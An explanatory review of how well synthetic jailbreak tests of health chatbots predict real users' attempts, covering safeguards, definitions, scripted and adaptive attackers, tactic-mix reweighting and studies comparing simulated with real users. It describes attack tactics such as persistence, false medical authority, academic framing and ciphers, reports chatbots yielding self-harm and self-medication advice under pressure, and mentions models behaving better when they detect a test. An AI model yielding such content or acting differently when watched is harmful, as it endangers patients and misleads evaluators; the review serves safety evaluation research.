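# How well synthetic jailbreak tests predict real users' attempts on health chatbots

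## What a synthetic jailbreak test of a health chatbot is meant to predict

A health chatbot is a conversational AI system that the public uses for health questions. Some companies build one for the purpose, as drug makers do for patients on their medicines, but a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT or Claude is also a health chatbot when people ask it health questions. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. OpenAI had earlier offered a limited group of users a separate health area, but over 70% of that group's health conversations took place outside it. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason, 25% to work out what is causing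 symptoms and 18% to get information they are uncomfortable talking about.

Developers and researchers test health chatbots with invented conversations in which a user tries to get something the chatbot should refuse. Readers often take the results as a forecast of what real users will extract. The accuracy of that forecast depends on what the test measured and what the reader wants to predict.

### The safeguards under test

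A health chatbot's safeguards can include the model's training, its system instructions and separate classifiers, which may trigger a crisis banner. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes all of these in its account of how it protects users in distress. During training, the developer rewards the model for appropriate answers until it tends to give them. The system instructions, or system prompt, are text the model reads before the conversation starts. A classifier is a separate, smaller model that scans the conversation for signs of danger. When Anthropic's classifier detects a possible crisis, the user sees a banner with helplines and, according to Anthropic's guidance for users, sometimes a short safety plan to fill in. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that ChatGPT's classifiers also block replies that go against the model's safety training, but sometimes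 rate content as less serious than it is.

Purpose-built health chatbots usually run on a model that another company developed. According to Doctor, Herring and Gorman, writing for Scale, a company that sells safety testing, a pharmaceutical company typically adapts an existing model to its own material, checks that it answers the intended questions correctly, and writes its policies into the system prompt. None of those steps tests how the chatbot responds when a user presses it for something outside those questions. Scale's team spent two weeks attacking one such chatbot that was already live, and the most serious failures it found were failures to refuse.

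A test can cover all of these layers or only one. Anthropic runs its self-harm evaluations without the system prompt to get a clearer view of the model's own tendencies. The results are useful, but they describe the model alone rather than the full product that patients use.

### What counts as a jailbreak

The word "jailbreak" comes from computer security, and its usual definition still describes an attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak as an adversarial procedure that aims to make a safety-trained model violate its policies. The attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and rewrites it. The attack succeeds if the reply fulfils the original request.

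For health chatbots, it makes more sense to define a jailbreak attempt without assuming an adversary, as a user's effort to get an answer that the chatbot's safeguards should withhold, whether or not the effort succeeds. A patient might ask how much of a prescription drug to take, be told to see a doctor, and reply that she cannot get an appointment for a month. She wants a dose, and may not know that a safeguard exists, let alone be planning to defeat it. The definition also covers the parent who insists on a diagnosis, the person in crisis who looks for a self-harm method, and the hobbyist who is curious about what the chatbot will do.

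The definition is based on what the user is trying to get. Others are based on what the chatbot produces. The two can differ, which is why *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) treated an attacker's intent separately from the realised effect. OpenAI's main safety score for sensitive conversations measures only the outcome. According to an addendum to OpenAI's description of GPT-5, a grading model checks whether the reply contains anything the company's policies disallow. A count of harmful outcomes therefore includes answers the user wasn't seeking and omits attempts the chatbot refused, which a count by intent would include.

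A user's intent is hard to infer from a transcript. In *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), human annotators labelled the user's purpose in 609 conversations that users of a Korean social chatbot had posted online. They saw no testing purpose in 300 of them. The annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and GPT-4 matched their final labels 38% of the time, mostly because it labelled casual chat as testing. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also points out that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress.

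Researchers also use different labels for much of the same conduct, which adds to the confusion. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) built 600 conversations in which a patient holds an unsafe belief and pushes the chatbot to endorse it, citing personal experience, then friends and family, then something read online, and finally demanding agreement. They call the chatbot's failure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) have a simulated patient apply urgency, then false authority, then emotional pressure, and they call this a jailbreak attack. A search for the word "jailbreak" will miss the first study.

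It is also hard to decide what counts as a successful jailbreak. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) describe definitions ranging from mere non-refusal to a correct, complete and usable answer. They applied the strictest definition to samples of replies that earlier benchmarks had counted as successes, and on three of four benchmarks between 22% and 51% of the sampled replies failed. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) also checked whether jailbroken answers were correct. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbroke them. The models answered the questions, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

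An error in a weapon recipe makes it less dangerous, but an error in a dose can be the worst case because a patient may act on it. A health test that counted a jailbreak as successful only when the answer was usable would miss some of the most dangerous failures, so the criterion has to vary with the request. Usability is a reasonable standard when the information itself is harmful, as with a self-harm method, but a poor one when the harm comes from following bad advice. Wu and colleagues offer their method as a complement to other checks.

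A test may also count answers as unsafe that the chatbot was never meant to withhold. Sheoran and Hao's test starts from 466 patient-style prompts in five risk categories. In one category, misdiagnosis, people describe symptoms and ask what they have, which a quarter of American adults use chatbots for. The judge marked 70% of GPT-4.1-mini's first replies in this category as unsafe, before the test applied any pressure. Sheoran and Hao see this as a persistent weakness in the model, but the judge could equally have been applying a rule that the developer never meant to enforce. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in a well-known general benchmark, where complying would clearly have broken the provider's policy for only one of ten "harmful" prompts about political activities.

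### Kinds of test, from least to most realistic

A synthetic scenario is a test conversation in which researchers or a model wrote the user's messages. After running many scenarios, testers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge marks as having obtained prohibited content. The judge is now usually a language model that labels conversations or replies, called an LLM judge.

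The simplest scenario is a single prompt and the chatbot's reply. A fixed script has several turns, each consisting of a user message and the chatbot's reply, and the tester sets all the user's messages in advance. MedPRESS is a fixed script of five turns. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, also uses fixed scripts in effect, because an automated attacker composed about 50,000 conversations and the benchmark then puts the attacker's questions to other models. Scripts are easy to rerun and give every chatbot the same words. But unlike a real user's messages, scripted messages can fail to fit the chatbot's replies. For example, the third message may complain about a refusal that never happened.

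A template fixes the order of the tactics but leaves the wording open. In Sheoran and Hao's version, a language model rewrites each message after seeing the chatbot's reply, but it must still go from urgency to authority to emotion. An adaptive attacker, which can be a person or a model, follows no set order and chooses each message after reading the chatbot's last reply. In Sheoran and Hao's live condition, GPT-4o-mini received the whole conversation, a list of possible tactics and the instruction to get harmful medical information out of the chatbot by whatever means worked best.

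Few patients do it that way. A simulated user, a language model instructed to play a patient or other user, can instead have a patient's aims, such as pain relief or reassurance. Other tests use human red teams, people who try to make the system fail. In *The PIEE Cycle*, Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure for clinicians to do this themselves. It includes repeatedly refining a request, appealing to medical rank, and hiding harmful cases among harmless ones. The procedure is still a concept and is being validated.

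This ordering concerns form, and its top rank is debatable. A human red-teamer types like a real user, but she is working through a list of tactics and isn't ill. A simulated patient may resemble a real one more closely in its goals but less closely in its writing. Even a perfectly lifelike conversation doesn't show how often such conversations happen.

### Three different predictions

Saying that a test "predicts" real behaviour can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

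A test may be meant to rank chatbots by safety. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a test's biases often don't cancel out in such a comparison, although ranking looks like the least demanding use of a test. Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same underlying quantity and each measures it properly. Retries violate the first condition, because an attack that works once in a hundred tries will succeed 98% of the time if the tester allows 392 tries and counts any success. Judges violate the second when their errors lean in different directions for different systems. In one of the paper's examples, two systems each give way to exactly half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. It reports average success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because its errors are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly misses on the second.

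The length of the test also affects how models rank. In Sheoran and Hao's live condition, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe replies to 34.8% of opening prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.8%, a statistical tie. By the fourth turn, the figures were 78.8% and 4.1%. A buyer relying on a single-prompt test would have concluded that the choice between them made no difference.

Or they may mean that the test predicts whether a failure will become more or less common after an update. Anthropic's own figures on suicide and self-harm conversations allow a rough check of whether different tests show the same trend. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single prompts that involved clear risk, and its successor Opus 4.5 to 98.6%. In multi-turn scenarios the scores were 56% and 86%. Anthropic also ran a replay test, in which each model was given a real conversation up to a user message and wrote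 the next reply. On these conversations, which users had shared as feedback, Opus 4.1 scored 36% and Opus 4.5 scored 91%. Failures therefore fell on all three tests, by half on the first, about two-thirds on the second and six-sevenths on the third. The shared direction is encouraging, but none of the tests measured how often the two models failed in actual use.

The most ambitious thing a test could predict is the deployment rate, or how often failures occur in real use, per message or per conversation. Regulators and hospitals would probably most want this number. It can't be calculated from an attack success rate alone, because every conversation in an attack test is an attack, and the test doesn't measure what share of the public's conversations contain one.

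### The tactic mix

A little arithmetic shows how these predictions come apart. Let *s* stand for a tactic and *f(s)* for the share of attempts with that tactic that succeed. Let *q(s)* be the tactic's share of the attempts in the test, and *p(s)* its share of the attempts that real users make. Then:

Test rate = Σ *q(s)* *f(s)*

Real rate per attempt = Σ *p(s)* *f(s)*

The overall jailbreak success rate in a synthetic test and the rate among real users are both averages of the same success rates for each tactic, but with different weights. Suppose a chatbot faces three tactics: ciphers, which hide the request in a code; role-play, which presents it as part of a fiction; and persistence, which means asking again after a refusal. The numbers below are invented.

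| Tactic | Success rate *f* | Test mix *q* | Adds to test rate | Real mix *p* | Adds to real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | 2% | 50% | 1.0 points | 1% | 0.02 points |
| Role-play | 10% | 40% | 4.0 points | 19% | 1.9 points |
| Plain persistence | 30% | 10% | 3.0 points | 80% | 24.0 points |
| Total | | 100% | 8.0% | 100% | 25.9% |

The jailbreak success rate in the test is 8%, but real attempts succeed about 26% of the time, because the testers devoted half their effort to a clever tactic that few patients use and that rarely works.

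Suppose that one conversation in 200 contains an attempt, and that nobody tries twice in the same conversation (people do, and repeated attempts over a long conversation change the calculation). The deployment rate is then 1/200 of 25.9%, or about 0.13% of conversations, and the test's 8% is about sixty times too high. The same test result is therefore far too low as a forecast per attempt and far too high as a forecast per conversation, so a reader who doesn't specify which is meant can use it to justify either worry or reassurance.

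Two chatbots can also rank differently under the test mix and the real mix. Suppose that on a second chatbot, ciphers succeed 20% of the time, role-play 12% and persistence 10%. Under the test mix it scores 15.8% and looks about twice as bad as the first. Under the real mix it scores 10.5% and is much safer than the first. Trends can reverse too. If an update to the first chatbot cuts role-play successes from 10% to 2% but persistence successes rise from 30% to 33%, the test rate drops from 8% to 5.1% while the real rate rises to 26.8%. Neither reversal can happen if one chatbot or version does better on every tactic, because it then does better under any mix. This is a good reason for testers to publish results for each tactic.

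The obvious remedy is to reweight these results by keeping each measured *f(s)* and replacing the test mix with the real one, which has to come from records of use such as chat logs. Even if the real mix is unknown, the real rate must lie between the lowest and highest measured *f(s)*, because it is a weighted average of them. In the example, that range is 2% to 30%.

Reweighting has a cost in precision. If the test above consisted of 200 attempts, only 20 of them used persistence, and 6 succeeded. Six out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%, and the real mix puts four-fifths of the weight on that one shaky figure. (Estimating the deployment rate directly is harder still, because the event is so rare.)

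It also assumes that *f(s)* is the same in tests and in real use, and there are several reasons to doubt that. A language model playing a persistent patient may be more or less skilful at persisting than a frightened person. The success rate can also depend on the request as well as the tactic, so that persistence gets a model to reveal a dose more easily than a self-harm method. Letting *s* stand for the pair would account for this, but there would be many more combinations to measure. The model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would with a patient. The tested system may also differ from the deployed one. Sheoran and Hao gave their models no system prompt and regard their results as a lower bound on the safety of real products, which is right as long as the product's instructions only make the model more cautious.

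Reweighting cannot account for a tactic that the test omits, because there is no measurement to weight. Suppose that a tenth of real attempts use a tactic outside the table and the other nine-tenths follow the real mix as before. The known tactics contribute 23.3 points and the unknown one contributes anything from 0 to 10, so the real rate lies between 23.3% and 33.3%. Running the same test on ten times as many prompts would not narrow that range. A test made up of separate, self-contained conversations omits, for example, the cases OpenAI describes in which a user shows signs of harmful intent in one conversation and makes the related request in another, where it looks innocent.

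## Laboratory tests with scripted and adaptive attacks

Reweighting starts from success rates measured in controlled tests. For health questions, Sheoran and Hao show most clearly how much those rates depend on the attacker. In their benchmark, MultiTurnPSB, they send the same 466 opening prompts to one model, GPT-4.1-mini, and vary how much freedom the attacker has over the next three messages.

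### Three attackers, one chatbot

Sheoran and Hao also ran a fixed template, with follow-up messages that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, alongside the live attacker and the template-adaptive condition, in which a model rewords the template as it goes. GPT-4o-mini also judged every reply on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full violation), and the researchers counted scores of 3 and above as unsafe. The table shows the share of unsafe replies at each turn and includes two further runs against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

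| Chatbot | Attacker | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Fixed template | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Template-adaptive | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Live (GPT-4o-mini) | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Live (GPT-4o-mini) | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Live (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 32.8% | 49.4% | 27.7% | 33.7% |

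Letting the attacker reword its messages made almost no difference by turn four, but the unsafe rate rose another 19 points when it could also choose its tactics. Sheoran and Hao conclude that the choice of tactic matters far more than the wording. However, some of the live attacker's advantage may come from repeating the request, which any patient can do. In their breakdown, about half of the live attacker's second messages (238 of 466) used no particular strategy and only restated the request, and the unsafe rate had already jumped to 77.7% by then. The templates never simply repeated the request at that turn, because their second message always had to add urgency.

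The rise was steepest for health misinformation (15.0% to 83.8%) and harmful medical advice (6.1% to 61.6%), the two categories in which GPT-4.1-mini had looked safest in single-prompt tests.

Most of the replies behind the 78.8% were partial failures. Of the 466 fourth replies, 38 (about 8%) received a 5, meaning that the attacker got a full answer to a prohibited question. The 78.8% is the more relevant figure if even a partial answer is too dangerous. These scores are somewhat uncertain because the judge read only the latest message and reply, so it could not score harm that built up over several turns. It was also the same model as the attacker, which may have made it lenient towards conversations it had helped to write.

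Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, and by the fourth turn it pointed out the manipulation in 38.8% of its replies. But the 19-fold gap between the two chatbots was measured with only one attacker, GPT-4o-mini. When another instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the attacker, Claude's unsafe rate at turn two was 49.4%, compared with 28.3% under GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini had mostly restated the request or appealed to emotion, whereas the Claude attacker relied on claims of medical authority and academic framing. Sheoran and Hao did not test the Claude attacker against GPT-4.1-mini, so it isn't known whether a more skilful attacker would narrow the gap.

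### An attacker that refuses its role

The run with Claude as both attacker and chatbot went wrong because the attacker increasingly refused to write the attack, despite instructions to act as an expert red-teamer. It refused 37 times out of 466 at turn two, 150 times at turn three and 251 times at turn four. The software had no check for this and passed each refusal to the chatbot as if the patient had written it. These messages were easy to answer safely because the supposed patient was declining to manipulate an AI.

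The judge scored these exchanges like any others, which lowered the unsafe rate. At turn four, 33.7% of the 466 replies, or about 157, were unsafe, but the attacker sent only 215 genuine attacks. If every unsafe reply followed a genuine attack, the unsafe rate among those attacks would reach its upper limit of about 73%, more than double the published figure. Dropping the refusals wouldn't give a reliable estimate either, because the attacker may have refused the most dangerous requests most often, leaving a milder set.

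Sheoran and Hao treat only the second turn of this run as valid and advise testers to check explicitly for refusals. GPT-4o-mini never refused in 1,398 attack messages, so it was the more dependable attacker, but the turn-two results suggest it was also the weaker one. A safety-trained model might also accept the role but write weak attacks, which a refusal filter would not catch.

### Follow-up questions without pressure

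*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) uses 500 fixed three-turn conversations without pressure tactics. In the first message, a user describes a serious illness, such as a worsening wound infection, asks for medication advice and says they plan to treat themselves. The two follow-ups seek the same advice in a different way, for example by asking what doctors usually prescribe, what another patient might take or what to request at a pharmacy. A language model drafted the scenarios, and two physicians reviewed every one.

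Eight models replied in all 500 conversations without a system prompt. GPT-4o labelled each of the 12,000 replies based on the whole conversation up to that point. It marked a reply as unsafe if the reply helped the user carry out the plan by recommending or confirming a drug or type of drug, giving a dose, suggesting a substitute or helping the user obtain the drug.

The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% on the opening message to 63.0% on the first follow-up, then fell to 53.1% on the second. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of conversations. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later turned unsafe. Jamil and Schmitt call this change "collapse".

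| Model | Unsafe first reply | Unsafe at any turn | Collapse after a safe first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 35.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 58.8% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 74.2% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 80.8% | 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 90.6% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 97.2% | 96.2% |

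Four of the 28 pairs of models rank in opposite orders in the first and last columns. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-5.4 Mini on the opening message but hardly ever kept to its refusals.

Mild follow-up questions often led to unsafe answers after a safe first reply. Asking what other people take did so 79.9% of the time and asking for educational reasons 75.5%, but asking about pharmacies only 21.5%. The researchers did not assign the follow-ups at random, so part of the difference may come from the illnesses they accompanied. Together with the results for restated requests in MultiTurnPSB, this suggests that a persistent user needs little technique to get an unsafe answer.

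The definition of unsafe is strict, though. A reply that confirms the usual antibiotic counts as unsafe even if it also tells the user to go to hospital, because the user has said they plan to treat themselves. The rule is defensible, but many clinicians would probably consider such a reply much less serious than one that gives a dose and no warning, and both count equally in the headline rate.

The judge's labels mostly agreed with those of two physicians who independently labelled 400 of the conversations. After settling their disagreements, the physicians found an unsafe reply in 70.5% of these conversations, compared with the judge's 66.0%, so the judge missed some failures. The exact percentages are less reliable, because several models' figures, especially Grok 4.3's, changed from an earlier run that Jamil and Schmitt had done under less uniform settings. They also state that their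 rates measure vulnerability under the test protocol, not how often real users receive unsafe advice.

### An attacker with several tries

In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) automated the attack much further. Their system, DAS ("dynamic, automatic and systematic"), tested 15 models for robustness, privacy, bias and false medical claims, and a sixteenth for robustness only. The article appeared in July 2026, but the newest model tested was a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro from June 2025.

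The study's robustness test found a 94% "jailbreak" rate, where a jailbreak means that a correct answer became wrong. The test did not involve attempts to obtain prohibited content. The team took multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and kept 100 that each model had answered correctly. An attacking model then altered each question for up to five rounds. It could add irrelevant details, misleading cues or answer options, insert an impossible measurement, remove the right option, or invert the question. If one alteration failed, it tried another or a combination, and it stopped at the first wrong answer.

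Retries raise this score too, so the 94% describes an attacker who gets several tries, not a patient who asks once. Some of the alterations resemble what patients write, such as mentioning a relative's unrelated diagnosis or insisting on their own explanation for a symptom. Others apply only to exam questions. The most effective one, inverting the question, succeeded 60% of the time on average, but it requires a multiple-choice question, which patients don't have.

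A second robustness test used 192 cases from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with grading criteria that physicians wrote. The cases are open-ended, which is closer to how people use a health chatbot. The attacker had one attempt per case, and the six models tested failed 76% of the time on average. But the attacker knew the grading criteria. It picked one that the model had met, such as referring the patient to an emergency department, and rewrote the user's message to make the model fail it. Real users might write such a message by accident, but they could hardly do it deliberately because they don't know the criteria.

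The privacy test most closely resembles an ordinary jailbreak. Pan and colleagues wrote 81 requests that would breach American or European privacy rules if a model carried them out. Most were requests that people handling others' medical records might make. Without any attack, the models complied with 86% of the requests on average. A system instruction to follow privacy law reduced this to 67%.

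In the bias test, a model failed if its recommendation changed after the attacker altered the case. Adding one sentence of misleading context, such as an authority's opinion, changed 81% of recommendations, while rewriting the patient's account in an emotional tone, such as anger or anxiety, changed 24%. The test for false medical claims used no adaptive attacker. Its 131 prompts came from a collection that had already produced errors in the baseline replies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its high error rates can't be applied to ordinary questions.

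### When a script stops making sense

A fixed script has a different weakness because its author has to guess the chatbot's replies. In *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, Schoene and Canca (2025) wrote a script with nine user messages about self-harm and another with eleven about suicide. Both open with a direct request that signals the user's intention to come to harm. The user later presents the request as academic but never retracts that intention.

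The pair tried the scripts on six chatbots: paid ChatGPT-4o, free ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Pi. In their results table, the safeguards failed in four of the six on the self-harm script and in two, paid ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity, on the suicide script. (They write in the introduction that five chatbots failed at least one script, but the table shows four.) A practising doctor reviewed the information and confirmed that it could lead to lethal harm.

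These results are hard to turn into rates. Schoene and Canca report one outcome per chatbot and script and acknowledge that they set no threshold for failure. They marked Claude 3.7 Sonnet as failing on self-harm, although they describe it as listing no explicit methods or tools. The free version of ChatGPT-4o resisted both scripts and the paid version failed both, but one outcome per script can't show whether the products differ or the results varied by chance between runs.

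The scripts are also written as if the attack is working. Partway through the suicide script, the user thanks the chatbot for a list and asks for more detail on each item, and later messages thank it again. If the chatbot has refused to give a list, these messages make no sense. Schoene and Canca ran the scripts by hand, so they adjusted some messages slightly and stopped some conversations once the chatbot kept refusing. An automated run that sends every message regardless can't make these changes.

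It is hard to say whether the resulting error makes a chatbot look safer or less safe than it would with a user who had actually read the refusal. The chatbot might look safer because it notices that the list doesn't exist and becomes more careful, or because it recognises that it is being tested. It might look less safe because it accepts the premise that it had already helped and continues. When Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) reran the scripts on newer models in *Beyond Simulations*, nearly all the replies were safe, but better safeguards are only one possible reason.

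Careful writing can avoid much of the mismatch between scripted messages and the chatbot's replies. Jamil and Schmitt's follow-ups mostly make sense whether or not the chatbot has just refused, because a user can ask what doctors usually prescribe in either case. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, kept a script coherent for 21 turns. The user in their test asks for help with everyday tasks and mentions signs of distress along the way, rather than attempting a jailbreak. They chose tasks with predictable answers, then read 30 complete conversations and found only mild inconsistencies, such as a user who carried on planning a trip after the model had declined to help with it. They acknowledge that when a model asks how the user is feeling, the next message is still about the task, which no amount of checking can fix.

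### Whose idea of an attack

Every scenario reflects its writer's idea of how users attack, and testers who write their own may choose attacks that their system handles well. Patil (2026) provides a small check on this in *CivicShield*, which proposes a set of safeguards for government chatbots, not health chatbots. A simulated version of the safeguards detected 76.7% of 30 harmful requests that Patil wrote in the style of HarmBench, a public benchmark, and 71.2% of the requests in HarmBench itself. For JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, it detected 70.0% of his 20 imitations and 47.0% of the originals.

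Patil concludes that self-written scenarios overstate detection. This is plausible, but the samples are so small that the confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons (48% to 86% against 38% to 57% in the JailbreakBench comparison). The "real" sets he uses are benchmarks, not records of what the public typed. The result is a reason to distrust tests that developers write for their own products, but it doesn't show how much either kind of scenario differs from what actual users type.

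Ciphers are one tactic that researchers study despite little sign that patients use them. Joshi (2026), in *Differences in Safety Risks Across Languages in Health-Relevant Queries*, found that encoding harmful requests often defeated GPT-4's safeguards in English, Spanish and Hindi. The researchers took these requests from a research dataset and encoded them themselves, so the experiment can't show whether patients write this way.

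Stamatis and colleagues describe a case that resembles a cipher attack. A user of Ash, a mental health chatbot, had a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's separate safety classifier missed it, but the main model understood it and offered crisis resources. As far as the description shows, the user was disclosing distress and not trying to extract anything. Testers can't judge from a single case how much weight to give ciphers in the real mix of tactics, but it suggests that people can use coded language with a health chatbot for reasons other than defeating its safeguards.

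### What controlled tests establish

In a controlled test, researchers can change one thing and hold the rest constant. Peart and colleagues gave each model the same five signs of distress, either together in one message or spread over the conversation. GPT-5.5, which they tested in mid-2026, met mental health support workers' standard in 59% of conversations when the signs came together and in 3% when they came gradually. The surrounding messages were identical, and the effect persisted when the researchers repeated the signs word for word, so spreading them out must account for most of the drop. Records of real use could hardly show this, because people who disclose distress gradually differ in many other ways from people who state it at once.

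Controlled tests can measure a safeguard's effect in the same way. Sheoran and Hao added a classifier that attached a warning to risky messages before they were passed to GPT-4.1-mini, and the rate of unsafe replies at turn four fell from 78.8% to 26.6%. The classifier also flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts, but these came from a benchmark of safe requests that look unsafe, so ordinary questions would presumably trigger it less often.

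GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 faced the same adaptive attacker, which had the same instructions for both. After the opening prompt, however, they received different messages because the attacker responded to what each had written. The test therefore compares how the two chatbots fare against that attacker. Comparing their answers to the same later message, such as the fourth, would require a fixed script.

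A controlled test can also prove that a failure is possible, and a single unsafe reply is enough, however contrived the conversation that led to it. Whether the failure is in a product or only in its underlying model depends on what the researchers tested. Schoene and Canca tested publicly available chatbots, so they showed that the products themselves could fail in 2025. Sheoran and Hao, and Jamil and Schmitt, showed only that the underlying models could fail.

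A test that finds no failures proves much less than one that finds some. If a chatbot gave no unsafe replies in all 500 of Jamil and Schmitt's conversations, its true failure rate on conversations of that kind could still be as high as about 0.6%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after no failures in *n* independent trials is roughly 3/*n*. That limit would apply only to users who follow the script.

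## Studies that compare simulated users with real people

The most direct test of how well simulated users represent real people is to give both the same task with the same chatbot. Several research teams have done this, mostly with users who wanted ordinary help and had no reason to get round a safeguard. The comparison closest to health chatbots comes from a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford.

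### Ten illnesses, with people and with simulated patients

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They then chose the level of care they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

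The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. In another run, they replaced the participants with a language model told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. It held 300 conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and chatbot.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
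| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and were worse at naming a condition. The simulated patients reproduced roughly half of the drop in naming conditions and none of the drop in choosing care. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would have expected the public to do much better than it did.

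In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, which means many participants saw a correct answer but left it out of their own answers. In 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 people left out necessary information at first, and only 7 of them added symptoms later. Some asked narrow yes-or-no questions, and one seems to have held back details on purpose to check the chatbot's suggestions. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

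A simulation that is too optimistic overall could still show which scenarios people will find hard. When the task was to choose the right level of care, the simulated patients showed this only weakly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose incorrectly, whereas people's answers varied. Bean and colleagues regressed people's scores on the simulated ones and found slopes of 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+, with margins of error from 0.25 to 0.38. Since the simulated scores were nearly all 0% or 100%, a slope of 0.33 means that people chose correctly about 33 percentage points more often in the scenarios that simulated patients always got right than in those they always got wrong. Ten scenarios per chatbot are too few to measure this difference well. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01,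 −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not predict people's scores.

The participants were also acting, since Bean and colleagues treated them as healthy volunteers and paid them £2.25 each to imagine an illness. They chose this design to limit the risks to participants, and acknowledge that it leaves out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. The trial therefore measures how simulated patients differ from people playing patients, but how people playing patients differ from actual patients remains unknown. The three models are also two years old, and newer ones may elicit more information from users.

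### Two comparisons from customer service

The most detailed comparisons come from customer service. Two teams used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and an AI agent handles the customer's requests, such as returning an order or changing a flight. The agent succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the right state and gives the customer any information the task requires.

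In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested one agent, GPT-4o, with different simulated customers. Over 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so changing only the simulated customer raised the agent's success rate by about nine points.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. There were three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how many times the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from zero to five. For each group of participants, they averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers across the six levels. The table gives the results for participants aged 18 to 34.

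| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

For young speakers of Standard American English, the agent's success rate differed from its rate with simulated customers by an average of 13 points across levels of difficulty. These errors offset one another, so the overall rate of 49.2% was close to the simulated average, which the choice of tasks had set at 50%. Among all US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five. Chance may explain part of these differences, because five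 runs are a noisy measure of difficulty. A task with a true success rate of 30% will fail five times in a row about once in six.

The difference between the two American dialects was statistically significant after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI, but the differences between countries were not. The dialect difference was widest among participants over 55. In that age group, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, although the latter group had only 22 people. A test with one kind of simulated customer could not have detected the difference between dialects.

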